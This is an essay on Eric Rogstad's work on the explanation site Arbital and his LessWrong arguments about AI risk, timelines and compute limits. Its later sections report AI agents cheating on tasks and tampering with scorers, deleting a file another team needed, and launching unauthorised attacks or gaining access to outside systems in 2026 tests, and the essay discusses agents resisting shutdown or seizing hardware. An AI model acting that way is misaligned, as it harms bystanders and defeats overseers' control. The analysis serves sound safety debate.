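# Eric Rogstad: Arbital, writing on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

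## Arbital: what it was meant to do, why it failed and what survives

Eric Rogstad is a software engineer who worked in 2016 and 2017 on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. Rogstad has argued about AI risk on the forum LessWrong and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, advises a large funder of AI safety work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for both subjects. People often call its regulars rationalists. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that focuses on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Alignment is also a major topic on LessWrong.

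Rogstad writes on LessWrong as ESRogs. The account gives no real name, so the identification is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The username looks like initials followed by a shortened surname, and the profile describes an engineer at the cryptocurrency company CoinList who gave money to the relaunch of LessWrong, a project close to what Arbital had been attempting. A second account uses his full name. Its comments, which LessWrong collects under *All of Eric Rogstad's Comments + Replies*, mostly date from the Arbital years and concern Arbital's own pages.

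Rogstad joined Arbital too late to be called a co-founder. Alexei Andreev, the programmer who ran the company, wrote the fullest account of the project after it closed. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) writes that he and Yudkowsky started work in January 2015, and that Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016. Andreev admits that his dates are fuzzy, but Rogstad, Zolayvar and Yudkowsky all reviewed the text before he published it, and they would probably have noticed if the fifteen-month gap were wrong.

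### The plan

Yudkowsky first pitched the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked up earlier attempts to build software for mapping knowledge, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and said no. Half a year later, he had no better idea for a startup and changed his mind. He reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good track record and that, at worst, the tool would be useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the software and Andreev wrote the code.

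By the summer of 2015, Andreev finally felt that he understood the whole project. It then had five parts, which the two meant to tackle roughly in order. The first part was explanations. Unlike a Wikipedia article, which collects facts about its subject, an Arbital page would teach one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a course for each reader. The second part was debate, with blog posts and comments on a topic gathered in one place. The third was notifications, which would alert readers to new replies and writers to proposed edits. The fourth was a rating system that would pick out good pages and comments and resist attempts to game it. Andreev thought that a good enough system could replace Yelp, the review site. The last part, karma, would score users and determine what they were allowed to do, which raised awkward questions such as how a reputation earned in mathematics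 should carry over to art.

Later that year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document about all this. The team had a running joke that Arbital would solve whatever problem came up in conversation.

They most wanted to explain AI safety, but they started with mathematics. They thought a site full of AI safety pages, most of them by Yudkowsky, would never come into general use, which would make it hard for its content to gain wide acceptance. They expected intuitive explanations of mathematics to build a respected general platform, whose reputation would help the AI pages.

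### How a reading path worked

The paths depended on what Arbital called requisites. A requisite was a concept with its own page that another page could either teach or require readers to know already.

Bayes' rule, for example, is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In its simplest form, it multiplies odds. If the odds on a hypothesis are 1 to 4, and the new evidence is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 to 4, so the probability rises from 20% to about 43%. A page explaining this might require two requisites, odds and conditional probability (the chance of one thing given another), and teach a third, Bayes' rule itself. The software can use those labels to work out which pages each reader needs first. A reader who knows conditional probability but not odds gets a page on odds and then the page on the rule. A statistician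 goes straight to the rule, and someone new to all of it starts further back. A later page, such as Arbital's own on the Bayesian view of scientific virtues, can list Bayes' rule as one of its requisites.

The system was hard to build. The team could not settle what should count as a requisite, edge cases piled up, and Yudkowsky kept finding the results unsatisfactory. They were tuning it on about 30 pages, which was very little to test on. Software that chooses a route for each reader needs several routes to choose from, so it needs several pages that teach the same thing to different people. Andreev later thought they should have called the feature good enough and moved on.

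The other numbers are small too. At the height of the mathematics period, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages each week and talked in the project's chat channel. Andreev recalls 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, so the traffic is weak evidence that Arbital itself attracted readers. Yudkowsky wrote a new guide to Bayes' rule to show off the platform, and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote one on logarithms. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but nobody could tell whether that was because of the format or Yudkowsky's prose.

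In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Its plan for making money was vague. The team expected to attract a great many users first and then find a source of revenue, and Andreev later conceded that the steps from users to revenue were too indirect.

Most of Rogstad's comments from these months are an editor's attempts to get good pages from volunteers. In one, Rogstad drafts a front-page appeal for help explaining the universal property, a core idea in category theory, which is a notoriously abstract branch of mathematics. The project would measure its progress by tracking the linked pages as they went from "redlinks" (links to unwritten pages) to stubs and then to something better. In another, Rogstad asks a contributor to make the explanation of each of three conditions easy to find, so that a reader stuck on only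 one doesn't have to search a whole paragraph.

### From explanations to claims

Around the time the money came in, the three employees concluded that things were going badly. Yudkowsky decided which features to build and how, and often overruled the others when they tried something their own way. Andreev grants that Yudkowsky always had a decent reason. But the team could not predict what he would want next, and he was not in the office every day, so work stopped while they waited for him. They decided to run the product themselves and ask him only for occasional advice.

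After about a month of deliberation they also gave up on mathematics and turned directly to debate. The new design centred on claims, pages that each stated a single proposition and let users record either a probability or a degree of agreement. Bloggers would create claims for the points they argued over, other bloggers would reuse them, and anyone could see where people agreed and disagreed. *Scalable ways to associate evidence (pro or con) with claims* (Gallagher, 2017) is a fairly typical example. It proposes that linking evidence to claims will do more for accuracy than elaborate voting and reputation systems, and invites readers to disagree. Another claim held that an off-Earth colony would be about as useful against the risk from AI as a warm scarf. Rogstad agreed, but added that a colony seemed a sensible precaution against pandemics and nuclear war.

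Rogstad's comments show the team working through small design problems that came up immediately. One was what to do with existing votes when an author reworded a claim. The thinking at the time was to allow the edit and grey out the old votes, although nobody had built this yet. Some propositions did not suit a probability, and for one of them Rogstad posted an alternative version with a scale of agreement. He also suggested a "wrong question" button for readers who felt that a claim missed the real issue, as long as this was rare. If it was common, the site might need a different kind of page, designed for discussion instead of voting.

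In December 2016, when LessWrong was in decline, alexei (Andreev's username) and Eric B (2016) publicly proposed in *Arbital as single conversational locus* that LessWrong's scattered conversations could come together again on Arbital. They listed Rogstad as a team member and Yudkowsky as an adviser, reported enough money for at least a year, and guessed that LessWrong would eventually become an archive with Arbital as its official successor. Rogstad criticized the text for confusing the role LessWrong used to play with the larger role Arbital was meant to play one day. He said LessWrong had never solved the problem of helping newcomers catch up on a long debate.

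The new course lasted a few months. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month off playing video games. He came back convinced that most rationalists wanted better online debate but would not work for it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the new course, while Andreev wanted to build a tool for blogging, which people already did. They considered running both projects at once, with Anna Salamon, another of Arbital's advisers, as mediator, but Rogstad and Zolayvar left and Andreev kept the company.

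In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev set a much more modest goal. He promised a good blogging platform and said he did not plan to fix online debate or replace LessWrong. The idea grew into a social network for mathematicians, with a separate channel for each of a user's interests, and many of the hundred or more mathematics bloggers he wrote to were enthusiastic. By the summer he could hardly bring himself to open his laptop. In January 2018 he announced that he was closing the company and handing the software to MIRI.

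### Competing explanations of the failure

Andreev's main regret is that the team kept building after it had a working version. He thinks it should have stopped and looked for anyone who would use Arbital straight away, for instance by moving over the Agent Foundations forum, a small site for technical work on alignment. Nobody on the team had the experience or inclination to do that. He also faults the leadership. At first he built things he did not understand himself, trusting Yudkowsky's judgment, and after Yudkowsky stepped back, three people shared every decision and argued over the smallest details.

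His other finding is hard to reconcile with these two. Almost everyone who heard about the mathematics site wanted to read it, but almost nobody would write for it. He says the same thing happened with claims. If so, a better recruiter or a firmer boss would only have run into the shortage of writers sooner, unless the recruits already wrote for reasons of their own. This is why Andreev turned to bloggers.

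Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments under the *Arbital postmortem*. He wrote that his design had included incentives for writers from the start, but the team ran out of time before building them. He also wrote that he had never expected any of the versions they built to attract many users, and that he had told the others so. One commenter replied that a project with time to change direction had time to build the missing features. Two others asked what the incentives were. Without a description of them, it is hard to give his point much weight, though it does affect what can be concluded from Arbital's failure. Andreev estimated that the finished software covered perhaps 15% of what Yudkowsky had in mind.

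Another commenter concluded from Andreev's account and Yudkowsky's replies that nobody had really tried the design, and suggested that it might be worth another attempt. Andreev thought this impossible because the details existed only in Yudkowsky's head. habryka, who had also worked at Arbital, agreed, saying that even after several long conversations with Yudkowsky, people kept proposing things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. A sceptic in the thread replied that a 55-page specification should have made the design clear to its readers. Both remarks can be true, and together they count against the design, because a plan is hard to carry out if it needs its author's approval at every step and the author has another job.

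Other commenters thought the whole question could have been answered for very little money. One, who had experience of startups, listed the assumptions Arbital rested on and a quick test for each. The team could have asked people to write explanations before building any software. It could also have put one guide on a plain web page, with the reading features coded by hand, to see whether readers signed up for more. This seems right, but only a request for actual pages would have revealed the problem. When the team asked around about the mathematics site, it got warm answers from people who were picturing themselves as readers. Asking people whether they would write might have misled the team as well. A commenter whom the team approached in 2016 recalls promising to think about it, partly out of a mild sense that enthusiasm was expected, and then writing next to nothing.

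The same commenter gives the best account of why a capable person would decline to write for Arbital. On Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, an answer can address one person's particular confusion, and thanks arrive within minutes. An Arbital page had no particular reader. Someone writing one page in a series had to rely on other people's explanations and fit into their framing, while someone writing the whole series had to keep all the earlier pages in mind and guess where an imaginary reader would get lost. The commenter names "Eric" as the person who asked, but it is unclear from the thread whether this was Rogstad or Eric Bruylant, who looked after Arbital's volunteers part time.

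Wikipedia is the obvious counterexample, since unpaid strangers did write it. An early editor of the Czech Wikipedia said in the thread that these were members of a committed community, not the passers-by clicking "edit" that people imagine. Members could earn rank, recognition, feedback and some power, and the editor saw almost no thought about such things in Andreev's story. Andreev accepted the general point but replied that Bruylant had done some of this work.

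The shortage of writers is the best-supported of these explanations. It appeared under two different designs, and someone who declined to write confirms it. It doesn't settle whether Rogstad and Zolayvar were right to want to continue with discussion. They had only a few months to try it, and later in 2017 a separate team relaunched LessWrong as a discussion site for the same community. By January 2018 Andreev was "pleasantly surprised" by how active it was and counted it as some evidence against his own pessimism. He also thought Arbital might have become that site had it kept going. However, members of the relaunched forum wrote posts and comments, which they were used to doing, so its activity is much weaker evidence that they would have maintained a network of linked claims.

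### The pages that survive

Arbital's website stayed up for years but its condition worsened. New users could not register, old ones could not log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 LessWrong's developers, working with MIRI, moved the public content to their own site. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (RobertM, jimrandomh, Ben Pace and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words of it, most of them on subjects relevant to alignment. RobertM and Ruby, who also co-wrote the announcement, posted a companion piece the same day, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*.

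The developers rebuilt a good part of the software too. They brought back claims, which was easy because LessWrong had once had a nearly identical feature for predictions. They also restored the short summaries that appear when a reader hovers over a link, redlinks, and the public "likes" that determine the order of pages in LessWrong's index of concepts. They revived lenses as well, which are alternative treatments of a page's subject that appear as tabs beside the original. One commenter defended lenses as a way to resolve the main dispute on any wiki, which is whose version stands. Someone who thinks a page is poor can write a rival version under their own name without changing the first author's work, and readers' likes determine the order. This would have addressed one objection from the reluctant mathematics writer, who did not want to fit an explanation into somebody else's frame.

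Requisites, which took much of the team's effort in 2016, fared worse. The reading paths and lists of prerequisites survive on the imported pages in a limited, read-only form, kept to preserve the structure of old content. Writers cannot use them on new pages.

The pages serve as a reference work inside a busy forum. Writers can link to a concept's page, and readers can like the page, react to particular passages, add a lens or edit the text. RobertM and colleagues set a higher bar for changes to the best of the imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. Of the 19 pages they recommend first, 16 deal with advanced AI, two with Bayes' rule and one with economics. So the subject that lasted is the one the team had held back because it lacked credibility. Andreev had anticipated this by 2018, when he wrote that AI safety had become respectable enough not to need mathematics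 as cover.

Several of the recommended pages explain ideas that later arguments about AI risk depend on. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue any kind of goal. The page on convergent instrumental strategies argues that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Corrigibility means that an AI lets its makers correct it after they discover that they gave it the wrong values. The page on epistemic and instrumental efficiency replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a stricter standard, which is that the agent never makes a mistake you could have predicted. Rogstad later cited this page with approval in a long reply to Yudkowsky.

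## The reply to Yudkowsky: can intelligence be had without a dangerous agent?

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on LessWrong on 5 June 2022, lists dozens of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would kill everyone if people built it with existing methods. Rogstad replied the same year in a comment with five numbered parts.

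The comments under *AGI Ruin* also leave no real doubt that ESRogs is Eric Rogstad. Someone copied in an answer to one of Rogstad's Twitter posts, and ESRogs replied that this comment had "started as a response to me". Rogstad had been puzzled that anyone thought it a bad sign that Yudkowsky was the one still writing such lists. He thought Yudkowsky could fairly have asked in 2007 why nobody else was looking into the problem. By 2022 there was plenty of other writing, including Arbital's pages on alignment.

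### The two theses

Yudkowsky began by assuming that his readers already knew two ideas and why they were true. Rogstad said this assumption was the part he most disagreed with. Both ideas concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. People often describe the goal with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The agent then picks the action whose outcome it expects to score highest.

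Orthogonality, which Arbital's pages also cover, is the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. A system could be a far better engineer than any human and have no goal except making more paperclips, so its builders can't count on it to become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. Instrumental convergence, the idea behind Arbital's page on convergent instrumental strategies, is the claim that computing power, money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. Even a machine that only fetches coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Together, these claims imply that a superintelligent agent with carelessly chosen goals would compete with people for the same matter and energy and win.

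Rogstad put the word "disagree" in quotation marks. He accepted versions of both claims but doubted they would matter much for the kinds of AI people would actually build.

### A predictor with an agent on top

His doubt started from how language models such as GPT-3 learned. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Rogstad, writing as ESRogs, guessed that the human brain does much the same with input from the senses, and that there is "a true and deep analogy" between the two. On this view, both are impressive because they are very good at compressing data and recognising patterns. He saw deliberate thought, in which a person sets goals and makes plans, as a fairly simple routine for getting useful work out of the pattern recognition, and compared it to writing prompts for GPT-3.

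If this is right, builders can choose whether to chain predictors together into something like an agent with something like a goal. Rogstad agreed that a superintelligent agent of this kind would be very frightening, however simple its agent part was. He proposed getting as much work as possible out of passive predictors and avoiding, as far as possible, agents that respond to the results of their own actions and are free to pursue open-ended goals. He pictured a collection of separate AI services, similar to what the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed. He conceded that he might just be repeating the old case for "oracle" or "tool" AI, which answers questions or does limited jobs on request.

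The comparison with the brain has held up reasonably well. MIT News' *The brain may learn about the world* covers two studies from 2023 in which models trained on unlabelled data showed activity patterns similar to those of mammalian brains. Ohmae and Ohmae (2025) argue that two large parts of the brain, the neocortex and the cerebellum, both build models of the world by predicting what comes next and learning from their errors. Neither source settles how much of human intelligence comes from prediction, and Rogstad's argument requires that nearly all of it does.

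Another problem is that if the agent part is only a short program wrapped around a predictor, anyone who has the predictor can write that program. James Payor, another commenter, thought Rogstad's plan was reasonable but saw no sign that researchers were coordinating to follow it. He expected people to use powerful pattern recognisers as components of unsafe systems. David Johnston was more hopeful. He pointed to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, which happen but are rare because people know the risk. He argued that fewer dangerous experiments with AI would substantially improve the odds of avoiding disaster over any given period.

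### Goals that stop at the edge of the board

Rogstad then supposed that people build agents anyway, and considered what the agents' goals would be about. Every utility function has a domain, the set of things that can change the score. That domain need not include future physical events, though it's easy to assume it does because humans evolved to care about them. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, has a score that depends only on an abstract game, and it isn't trying to accumulate wins over time. Rogstad thought DeepMind could make it vastly better at Go and it would still have no reason to break out and seize more computers to think about its next move, because it has no model of a world with computers in it.

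So what a goal is about can vary independently of intelligence, just as the goal itself can. Rogstad called this "orthogonality squared" and illustrated it with chess. He accepted the standard on Arbital's efficiency page and agreed that a human who plays chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, will lose. But he thought the human would have a chance if they were secretly playing a different game, in which the winner is whoever has the most pawns after ten moves. Each side starts with eight pawns, and AlphaZero might well give one up to bring its other pieces out faster, as chess players often do. A human who cared only about pawns could then be ahead by eight to seven after ten moves. AlphaZero would go on to win the chess game, so both sides would achieve their goals.

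The example is neat, but it depends heavily on the ten-move limit. AlphaZero takes pawns whenever that helps it win, even though capturing them is not its goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Over forty moves, a human who wanted to keep pawns would probably lose most of them, or the game would end in checkmate first. People need farmland and breathable air for much longer than the short period the example covers.

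Rogstad also argued that agents are a tiny subset of all possible programs, and that agents with goals about the real world are a tiny subset of agents. In Rogstad's view, whether something counts as an agent depends on its surroundings. AlphaGo stops being formidable if someone connects it to a chessboard, and Rogstad would stop being much of an agent in outer space without a suit. The argument about how rare such agents are is the weakest part of the comment, because companies don't pick programs at random. Rogstad admitted that people want useful systems and so will heavily favour agents that can act in the real world.

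Rogstad's "giant caveat" was that abstractions leak. DeepMind trained a program on particular hardware to do well on a particular measure, not on the pure game of Go, and the difference can produce clever and unexpected behaviour. He predicted that a system would short-circuit, for instance by finding a trick that satisfies the measure, rather than spontaneously start to model the whole universe and care about it. But he warned that the more people train open-ended agents to act in the world, or in a realistic simulation of it, the closer they come to a potentially lethal problem.

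Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied that a system can fail to care about atoms in different ways. One Go program may be unable to think about anything beyond the board, while another may understand physics but care only about the simulated game. Bensinger saw no reason why the second program wouldn't seize more hardware to play better, or take control of its own machine and edit the game. He argued that someone who cared only about what happens a year from now would still act today. Rogstad said it was a form of anthropomorphism to assume that an agent cares about the real world. He said AlphaGo's goal is about the game, whereas whether a computer keeps running the game is a fact about our world.

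Rogstad is right about AlphaGo, but Bensinger is also right about the program he describes, which matters more because most useful systems have to know something about the world. Johnston suggested an intermediate possibility, in which a program understands that changing its own code would help it win but never does so, because its training only involved legal moves. He proposed an experiment in which a game-playing AI has a "cheat button". The AI would learn to predict the results of moves, including that pressing the button always wins, and would separately learn to choose moves in games where the button has no effect. Johnston didn't know whether it would learn to press the button.

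### Can a predictor invent anything?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed that GPT-3 and the brain both update their picture of the world by predicting, but he rejected the conclusion Rogstad drew from the analogy. He thought that building a really good picture, with useful concepts that no human has had before, takes agency. An inventor, for example, chooses what to attend to, which book to reread and what question to ask, and gets better at choosing.

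Byrnes compared working out a new subject to playing a video game. A thought such as "maybe this is like that" is a move that opens up others, and the player often learns only much later whether it was good. The only reliable way to succeed at either is to try things and learn from the results, so Byrnes concluded that an inventive AI needs reinforcement learning (training by reward) applied to its own thoughts.

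Suppose a system's job is to help someone invent a better microscope. It has to notice a possible link between lenses and some branch of geometry, make learning the geometry a temporary goal, and plan how to reach it. A system that can do this could also work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it finish the job. Using an agent to build a picture of the world and then turning the agent off wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would be dangerous while building the picture.

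Rogstad asked whether people could get around this by dividing up the work. Ought, an AI research organisation, recommended systems that break a task into steps that humans can understand and supervise. Byrnes argued that such a system will get stuck if each part is given only its own small task, because hard problems don't divide cleanly. In an earlier engineering job, he had found that the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which someone responsible only for the laser would probably miss. If each part is instead given the overall goal and works towards it, he saw no obvious gain in safety from dividing the task. His test case was Claude Shannon's invention of the concept of information entropy in 1948, which is hard to imagine anyone splitting into assignments.

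This objection is more damaging than the others because it challenges the claim that agency is a thin layer. If a system has to steer its own learning to become inventive, nobody can build an inventive system without that steering. Rogstad moved partway toward this view. Johnston suggested that most of a system's intelligence comes from whichever stage of training does most of the optimising, and that a system which gets it from reinforcement learning might learn to act like an agent. Rogstad said this was probably right, and that such systems seemed scarier than ones that learn by prediction.

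### Whether safe systems are enough

Yudkowsky had already answered Rogstad's practical proposal in his post. He wrote that a sponge is very safe too, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He thought that whoever built AGI first would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He offered this as a rough guide to the power needed and said he did not advocate it.

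Such an act needs a plan that people could not have made themselves, since otherwise they could already carry it out. Yudkowsky argued that people therefore could not check the plan by working out all its effects. An AI also cannot learn to do it through a thousand failed attempts, so its abilities have to carry over to situations far from its training. He expected abilities to carry over much better than good intentions. He did not think imitating humans would avoid these problems, because human words are only a trace of human thought, and a system that became powerful by imitating them would have to contain something able to figure out the humans who wrote them.

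Rogstad was "not sold" on a single pivotal act, but he took up Payor's challenge to picture a system that isn't open-ended and could still melt all the GPUs. He suggested that a future version of GPT could produce thousands of candidate plans, rate them for feasibility, break each one into steps and rate them again. He thought this required no utility function. A commenter called TekhneMakre objected that the plan would depend on many scientific discoveries, which require goal-directed investigation. Johnston worried that plans good enough to be useful might also be good enough to be dangerous. Rogstad thought it mattered most whether the process that generated the plans was trying to deceive anyone. If it wasn't, people could ask it whether a plan was safe and add more sophisticated checks.

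Rogstad's procedure is still a search for a plan that achieves a goal, but a human holds the goal and decides whether to act, which is a real advantage. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because an honest predictor can produce a plan with consequences that neither it nor its users predicted. How much this matters depends on the pivotal act. Passive systems may be enough if people can get through the dangerous period with many modest pieces of work they can check, but probably not if somebody has to stop every rival at once.

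### Agents at work in 2026

Developers did not take Rogstad's advice. Companies now sell agents widely, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) notes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision. In many of these agents, a fairly simple program runs a language model in a loop, much as Rogstad expected. But developers also train the models with a lot of reinforcement learning, which he had agreed was scarier.

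Later tests support his prediction about short-circuiting. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this cheating is tampering with the scorer, which is the sort of trick Rogstad had in mind. Other shortcuts hurt bystanders, as when one agent freed up shared storage by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

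AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all of it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had left internet access on and some safeguards off, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

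Abstractions have also leaked in a literal sense. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

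AISI concluded that the agents in its exercise acted as they did to complete the task. This fits Rogstad's view that an agent's goal can stay narrow, with no interest in the universe at large. It also fits Bensinger's objection, because an agent pursued a narrow goal by involving outsiders. The exercise seems to weaken Rogstad's hope that such agents would mostly leave people alone and to strengthen his warning about agents with a wide remit in the real world. AISI has since begun to build tighter controls on internet access into its tests, which limit what an agent can reach whatever its goal.

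## Shorter arguments on forecasting, limits on computing power and coordination

The reply to Yudkowsky is unusually long for Rogstad. Most of the comments on LessWrong's page *All of ESRogs's Comments + Replies* are a few lines long, and many only ask what somebody meant. When a forecaster listed, with more than 50% confidence, things that neural networks would do by the end of 2025, Rogstad asked whether the figure applied to each prediction separately or to all of them together. The difference is large, since ten independent predictions at 60% each have only a 0.6% chance of all coming true. The ESRogs profile also links to two podcast interviews, one with Paul Christiano and one with Carl Shulman, who both study the risks of advanced AI.

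Four of the exchanges contain arguments of some substance. Two are about forecasting, one is about slowing AI down, and one is about how AIs might deal with each other.

### Sudden or gradual progress

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about whether AI would transform the world through gradual improvement or a sudden jump. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's gradual view could not explain the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small teams beat big corporations. Christiano expected large coalitions to beat small ones systematically, because large coalitions can raise more money and hire more people.

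One commenter took Christiano to mean that progress is smooth in crowded fields and jumpy in uncrowded ones, and objected that this depends on where you draw a field's boundary. Few others were working on heavier-than-air flight alongside the Wright brothers, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Rogstad, writing as ESRogs, didn't see why this was a problem. He expected progress to be jumpier in more narrowly defined fields, and argued that for a technology that could rival the rest of the world's output, the relevant scale is the world economy. Startups are not very jumpy on that scale, he argued, because the most successful had become billion-dollar companies within a few years but none had reached a trillion in less than a decade.

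Rogstad then suggested a model with two parameters: how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. All else equal, more effort makes progress smoother. Suppose each discovery adds one unit of progress on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. If a field makes four independent discoveries a year, its yearly progress will typically differ from the average by about half, compared with about a twentieth if it makes 400. A comment under *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* makes the same argument, that variance falls as more people search because each has a roughly independent chance of finding something.

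The commenter accepted Rogstad's point about boundaries but not his conclusion, arguing that a few discoveries matter enormously more than the rest, so averaging over many of them still leaves jumps. The Manhattan Project might look like a small step in military technology as a whole, but its small part of the field had a disproportionate effect. The commenter also suspected that the causation runs the other way, and that people crowd into a field because it offers many small, profitable improvements. Crowding would then be only weak evidence about what remains to be discovered.

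Rogstad had allowed for this, calling the values of the two parameters an open empirical question and saying progress could still jump with tens of trillions of dollars invested. He leaned towards smooth progress because even a brilliant idea takes a lot of fiddly work to put into practice, so the result reflects many draws from the distribution rather than one. This argument is good for aircraft or solar panels but weaker for software, where, as the commenter pointed out, it takes less work to get from an idea to a working version.

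AI companies have since come closer to breaking the record by reaching a trillion-dollar valuation within ten years of their founding. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, two months before the company turned ten, so it did not break the record. Anthropic, founded in 2021, would break it by reaching a trillion dollars before 2031. Even that would only partly weaken Rogstad's argument, because he had allowed that something could grow faster than any previous startup and thought the relevant scale was probably tens of trillions. A valuation also reflects the profits investors expect over many years, which is very different from a large share of the world's output in a single year.

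### Brains as a yardstick

In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her 169-page report used "biological anchors", estimates of how much computing a human brain does, or how much all of evolution did. It compared these with the computing power AI developers could expect to afford in later years. According to *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

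Yudkowsky replied with an essay that called this a trick that never works. He argued that two systems can consume the same amount of something and do completely different things with it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody should expect AGI as soon as a computer runs on 20 watts. He also thought the report's dates were too late.

Another commenter defended the anchors as useful for one "very narrow" purpose, and Rogstad asked why they weren't just useful directly. Someone who has no idea whether AGI is one year away or 10,000 should learn a great deal from an estimate of the brain's computing power. Rogstad conceded that this leaves out how efficiently machines use computing power compared with brains, but a forecaster can put a probability distribution on that too.

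The computing power that AGI needs is the brain's computing power multiplied by an efficiency factor, so the two add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty is 5 OOMs about the brain and 3 about the efficiency factor, and the two are independent. The total uncertainty is the square root of 25 + 9, or about 5.8 OOMs, and learning the brain's figure exactly cuts it to 3. If the uncertainty about efficiency is 20 OOMs instead, learning the brain's figure only cuts the total from 20.6 to 20. Yudkowsky's example of the 20-watt computer is like this second case. The disagreement therefore depends on how much anyone knew about the efficiency factor, and Rogstad didn't offer an estimate.

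He also complained that critics faulted the numbers for not being true upper or lower bounds, even though the report's headline called them anchors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, did value them as bounds, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* shows. His response to Yudkowsky, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, is closer to Rogstad's view and treats the method as a tool for informing forecasts.

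The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom, and says events have mostly vindicated its assumptions against its challengers. But it says a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is at the early end. It sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right and such AI soon transforms the world, the transformation will fall within the earliest tenth of the distribution in Cotra's report.

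Rogstad seems to have been right that the anchors were informative, because a range of a few decades is far narrower than one of 10,000 years. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, which was probably more useful to anyone making plans in 2021.

### A speed limit for training

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 LessWrong post, proposed that humanity limit the growth of AI training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. It modeled this limit on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target. The post left out both a policy and a justification so that people who disagreed about those could still support the number.

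The limit starts at 10^24 operations for the largest training run in 2022, and its exponent rises by 0.2 each year. It reaches 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, which the limit would not have allowed until March 2029. Adopting the limit would therefore have paused larger training runs for about six years.

Rogstad thought the limit should allow growth slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He worried about a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that exists but that nobody is using to train AI. AI was moving from a small share of the world's computing to a much larger one, so its use of computing power had to grow faster than the total. If a rule held it to the same rate as the total, the overhang would never shrink, and someone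 could break the rule and quickly build something much better than everyone else had. Removing all limits would eliminate the overhang but might rush the world into dangerous capabilities. Rogstad suggested slowing growth while still letting AI gradually use up the overhang.

A commenter, Hoagy, pointed out that the proposal already did roughly this. The limit grows by 0.2 OOM a year, a factor of about 1.58, so it doubles about every 1.5 years. Moore's law has a doubling time of two years, which is 0.15 OOM or about 41% a year. The limit therefore gains on Moore's law gradually, by about 0.05 OOM a year, and takes about 20 years to close a tenfold gap.

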